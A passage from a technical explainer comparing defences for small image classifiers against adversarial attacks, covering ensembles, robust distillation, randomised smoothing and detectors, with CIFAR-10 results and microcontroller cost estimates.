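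Jointly trained members can be weak on their own. Grefenstette and colleagues also trained a four-member ensemble jointly, and its members ranged from 49.0% to 79.1% in clean accuracy and from 23.7% to 43.9% in robust accuracy. The full ensemble reached 87.6% clean and 49.7% robust accuracy. It may do better because each member is more confident on the images where it is robust, and so has more influence on the average, but Grefenstette and colleagues did not test this. A device would have to run all four members on every image, because stopping after one or choosing one at random would be much less accurate.

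A jointly trained pair is in effect a single network with two separate branches. Its 5-point lead may therefore come from a better arrangement of the same number of weights rather than from the two members compensating for each other's weaknesses.

The lead is also uncertain. The study predates AutoAttack, and Grefenstette and colleagues tried a wider range of attacks only on the four-member ensemble. Its accuracy was 52% under 20-step PGD and 49.7% under the wider range. The same attacks might also lower the accuracy of the pair and the wider network, possibly by different amounts. The study reports average accuracies over three training runs but not how much the runs differed.

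The ensembles of two and four members both had 52% accuracy after 20 steps of PGD, although the larger one took twice as much computation to run. Yang and colleagues found something similar with smaller networks, where going from three adversarially trained members to eight added less than one point.

Newer work has improved the training of ensembles but has not settled the comparison with single models. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, give more weight to images on which the other members disagree. When member a trains alongside members b and c, the method penalises changes in its output under attack by

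$$e^{\mu|h_b(\tilde x)-h_c(\tilde x)|}\,\big\|f_a(\tilde x)-f_a(x)\big\|^2$$

Here x̃ is the attacked image, f_a is the output of member a, and h is the probability that a member assigns to the correct class. With μ = 5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a weight of about 20, while 0.8 and 0.7 give about 1.6. The ensemble's answer is most likely to depend on member a when the other two disagree.

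On CIFAR-10, the method reached 51.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, with 85.74% clean accuracy. The best of six earlier ensemble methods reached 47.71%. The method's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 59.25%, 7.5 points higher than under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated its robustness. The main comparison includes only other ensembles, so it does not show whether one larger network would have done as well.

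No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the equal-size test under AutoAttack. Efficient Ensemble Defense matched an uncompressed network, but this result is not a substitute for that test because the ensemble had much more training.

### How robust can one small network be?

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, provide a downloadable collection of robust models with their scores. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024. These are some of the results at 8/255:

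| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| 18-layer network, fast adversarial training | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| 18-layer network, improved data augmentation | 85.71% | 52.48% |
| 18-layer network, generated training images | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| One ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 49.25% |
| Three ResNet-50 members | 86.04% | 51.56% |
| WideResNet-94-16, the most robust in the collection | 93.68% | 73.71% |

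Training alone accounts for a 15-point difference between 18-layer networks that need about the same computation to run. This is three times the jointly trained pair's advantage over the wider network. Data augmentation, which alters the training images to add variety, and extra images from a generative model increase the computation needed for training, but not the computation on the device.

The three ResNet-50 networks together have about six times as many weights as an 18-layer network, yet the best 18-layer model is almost seven points more robust. An ensemble can therefore be less robust than a much smaller model with better training. This doesn't prove that ensembles are worse, because the ensemble is from 2020 and might also improve with generated images. The 18-layer model with improved augmentation also has almost the same scores as Li and colleagues' ensemble.

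The collection is of little use for microcontrollers. Even the 18-layer networks take about 11 MB at 8 bits per weight, which suits a phone or embedded computer. Croce and colleagues also exclude randomised defences, so the collection contains no randomised ensembles.

### Copying a large robust model into a small one

Distillation trains a small network, called the student, to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one, called the teacher. Only the student goes on the device, so running it costs the same as running any other network of its size. One robust version solves

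$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

T(x) is the teacher's output for the unaltered image, S is the student, and KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. If the teacher gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.2, the student learns to give similar probabilities for every altered version of the image.

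Distillation without adversarial training is not a reliable defence. Early experiments suggested that it made networks less sensitive to attack, but Carlini and Wagner designed stronger attacks that defeated it. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) describes adversarial training as the source of robustness and distillation as a way to transfer it. In *DARD*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise report that compact student models can gain robustness from large teacher models.

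The most robust teacher may not be the best one. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) classes a WideResNet-94-16 with 73.71% robust accuracy as a bad teacher and a smaller WideResNet-34-10 with 56.94% as a good one. Two teachers with almost equal robust accuracy, 64.20% and 63.38%, also get opposite labels. A designer therefore has to try several teachers rather than simply pick the one with the highest robust accuracy.

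A badly chosen teacher can make the student less robust. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025), a ResNet-18 student reaches 46.46% accuracy under AutoAttack without a teacher. The study averages the results of six distillation methods for each teacher, and calls the teacher effective if the average is more than 3 points above that figure and ineffective if it is more than 3 points below. An ineffective teacher therefore lowers the student's average to below about 43.5%, while an effective one raises it above about 49.5% with no extra work on the device.

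Several networks can also serve as teachers. The 2026 study of information bottleneck distillation describes an earlier method, B-MTARD, whose two complementary teachers gave the student a better balance of clean and robust accuracy. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) instead uses one set of altered images to challenge the student and another on which the teacher remains reliable. It reports the highest AutoAttack accuracy among the student methods it tested, on two student architectures. For a device with room for three members, the natural comparison for an ensemble is a single student with three times as many weights as one member.

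### A guarantee from noisy copies

All these scores can fall when someone finds a better attack. Adding random noise makes it possible to prove a guarantee, but only if the noise is used in the right way. In *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018) add noise after each block of layers and average several jointly trained networks. They report 57.94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack. Twenty steps is a short test for a defence with random gradients, and the score is not a guarantee.

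Randomised smoothing adds the noise to the image instead. It makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common class. Suppose the network gives that class on at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is above one half. Then no change to the image with a Euclidean length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome of the vote. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, a share of 80% gives a radius of 0.42, and 90% gives 0.64.

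The standard procedure estimates p from a sample, because nobody can test every possible noisy copy. It uses 100 copies to pick the class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) shows why an ensemble can raise p itself.

The network's margin is the score of the winning class minus the score of a rival. It varies from one noisy copy to the next, and the network answers differently whenever the margin drops below zero. Averaging the scores of k similar networks leaves the mean margin unchanged but multiplies its variance by

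$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k}$$

Here ζ is the correlation between the networks. The expression has the same form as the earlier one for averaged gradients, and the benefit of extra members levels off in the same way.

In an invented example with one rival class, the margin is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 1. A single network picks the winning class on 84% of noisy copies, which gives a certified radius of 0.50 at σ = 0.5. Averaging three networks whose margins have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard deviation to 0.82, which raises the percentage to 89% and the radius to 0.61. Using more noisy copies with the single network would estimate the 84% more precisely but would not raise it. If the mean margin is negative, however, averaging makes the ensemble pick the wrong class more often.

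### Certified radii at equal computation

Horváth and colleagues compared ten ResNet-110 networks with one ResNet-110 that used ten times as many noisy copies, so both systems needed the same number of network evaluations. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least the stated size. The average radius counts misclassified images as zero. These are the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5:

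| Training | Networks | Noisy copies | Average radius | Certified at 1.00 | Certified at 2.00 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With noise | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.552 | 22.4% | 3.8% |
| With noise | 10 | 100,000 | 0.648 | 29.8% | 0% |
| Consistency | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.752 | 36.4% | 14.6% |
| Consistency | 10 | 100,000 | 0.756 | 38.6% | 0% |

Consistency training also penalises a network for giving different outputs on differently noised copies of an image. This training already does part of what the ensemble does, and with it the average radii are nearly equal. The single network gains on the ensemble at a radius of 2.00, which cannot be certified with 100,000 noised copies even if all of them are classified the same way. The test used 500 images, so the difference between 36.4% and 38.6% is only 11 images.

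Even when the number of evaluations is equal, ten networks need ten times the storage and training of one. A fairer comparison in the same paper is between ensembles of small ResNet-20 networks and a single ResNet-110. After training with noise, an ensemble of three ResNet-20s had only 47% as many weights as the ResNet-110 but a larger average radius at σ = 0.25 (0.486 against 0.450). With consistency training, an ensemble of five had 79% as many weights and practically the same radius (0.547 against 0.546). The ensemble of five took the same time as the ResNet-110 to certify the test images and a similar time to train.

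However, ResNet-110 is a weak baseline. It is much deeper than ResNet-20 but no wider, and after training with noise its average radius at σ = 0.5 was 0.535, compared with 0.534 for a single ResNet-20. The extra layers brought almost no benefit, so a wider network might have been a stronger baseline for the ensemble.

The guarantees are also modest compared with the usual perturbation budget, a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, the best ensemble of ten in the σ = 0.5 experiments certified 25.0% of images, and a single network trained the same way certified 23.4%.

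### Could a microcontroller afford this?

One 96 KB CIFAR-10 network takes about 0.24 seconds per image on the F401RE microcontroller from the earlier example. The standard procedure needs 100,100 evaluations per image, which would take nearly seven hours. A three-member ensemble would take about 20 hours and, at the power draw assumed earlier, use about a tenth of the camera's 10 watt-hour battery.

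Horváth and colleagues reduce the work in two ways. If the radius is fixed in advance, the system can start with 100 noisy copies and continue only when the result is unclear. It can also skip the remaining members when the first few agree. Together, these methods made certifying the ten-network ensemble up to 67 times as fast. For a single network, stopping early cut the number of noisy copies by up to a factor of 34, but the microcontroller would still need about 12 minutes per image on average.

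A designer could accept a smaller guarantee. If 100 noisy copies choose the class and another 100 all agree with it, the guaranteed radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.75. This takes 49 seconds, which is too slow for a doorbell but might be acceptable for a sensor that checks a plant once an hour. Certifying images in a data centre does not avoid the repeated runs, because the guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies and not to a single run of the network.

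### Three ways to use the same memory

Suppose a designer has room on the F401RE for three of the 96 KB networks. One option is a single network 1.73 times as wide, which has three times as many weights. Others are three averaged members, or one network with a detector of the same size. The table assumes that running time grows in proportion to MACs:

| Option | Flash for weights | Peak working memory | Time per image | Energy per image |
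|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One larger network | 288 KB | 83 KB | 0.73 s | 37 mJ |
| Three members | 288 KB | 48 KB | 0.73 s | 37 mJ |
| One network and a detector | 192 KB | 48 KB | 0.49 s | 24 mJ |

The larger network barely fits, because the chip has 96 KB of working memory and the program needs some of it.

The best evidence on the effect of using a larger network comes from Grefenstette and colleagues, whose result rose from 44% to 47% when they used a network with about 2.25 times as many weights. But their networks were hundreds of times larger than the ones considered here. Extra capacity may matter more in small networks, since Mądry and colleagues found that training very small networks against PGD can stop them from learning anything useful. No AutoAttack score is available for a 288 KB network.

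The jointly trained pair's 5-point lead is encouraging for a three-member ensemble, but it comes from the same very large networks. At a smaller scale, Yang and colleagues measured 48.2% robust accuracy for three adversarially trained ResNet-20 members at a budget of 0.03. The earlier randomised-ensemble experiments gave 45.66% for a single ResNet-20 under PGD at 8/255. These results come from different laboratories, and neither study tested a wider single network. One ResNet-20 takes about 270 KB at 8 bits, so three would not fit on this board.

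The detector needs the least computation of the options but has the least evidence behind it. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked a detector-based defence, its robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, and its detectors still flagged 5% of ordinary images. A designer would need the same figures for a detector of this size, attacked together with its classifier.

If the larger network fits in working memory, it is the more sensible starting point, because small ensemble members are likely to lack capacity. If it does not fit, three jointly trained members can use the otherwise unused flash memory. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained three ResNet-20 members in 11.5 hours. The networks here are smaller, so a designer could probably train both versions and test them against attacks within a few days.
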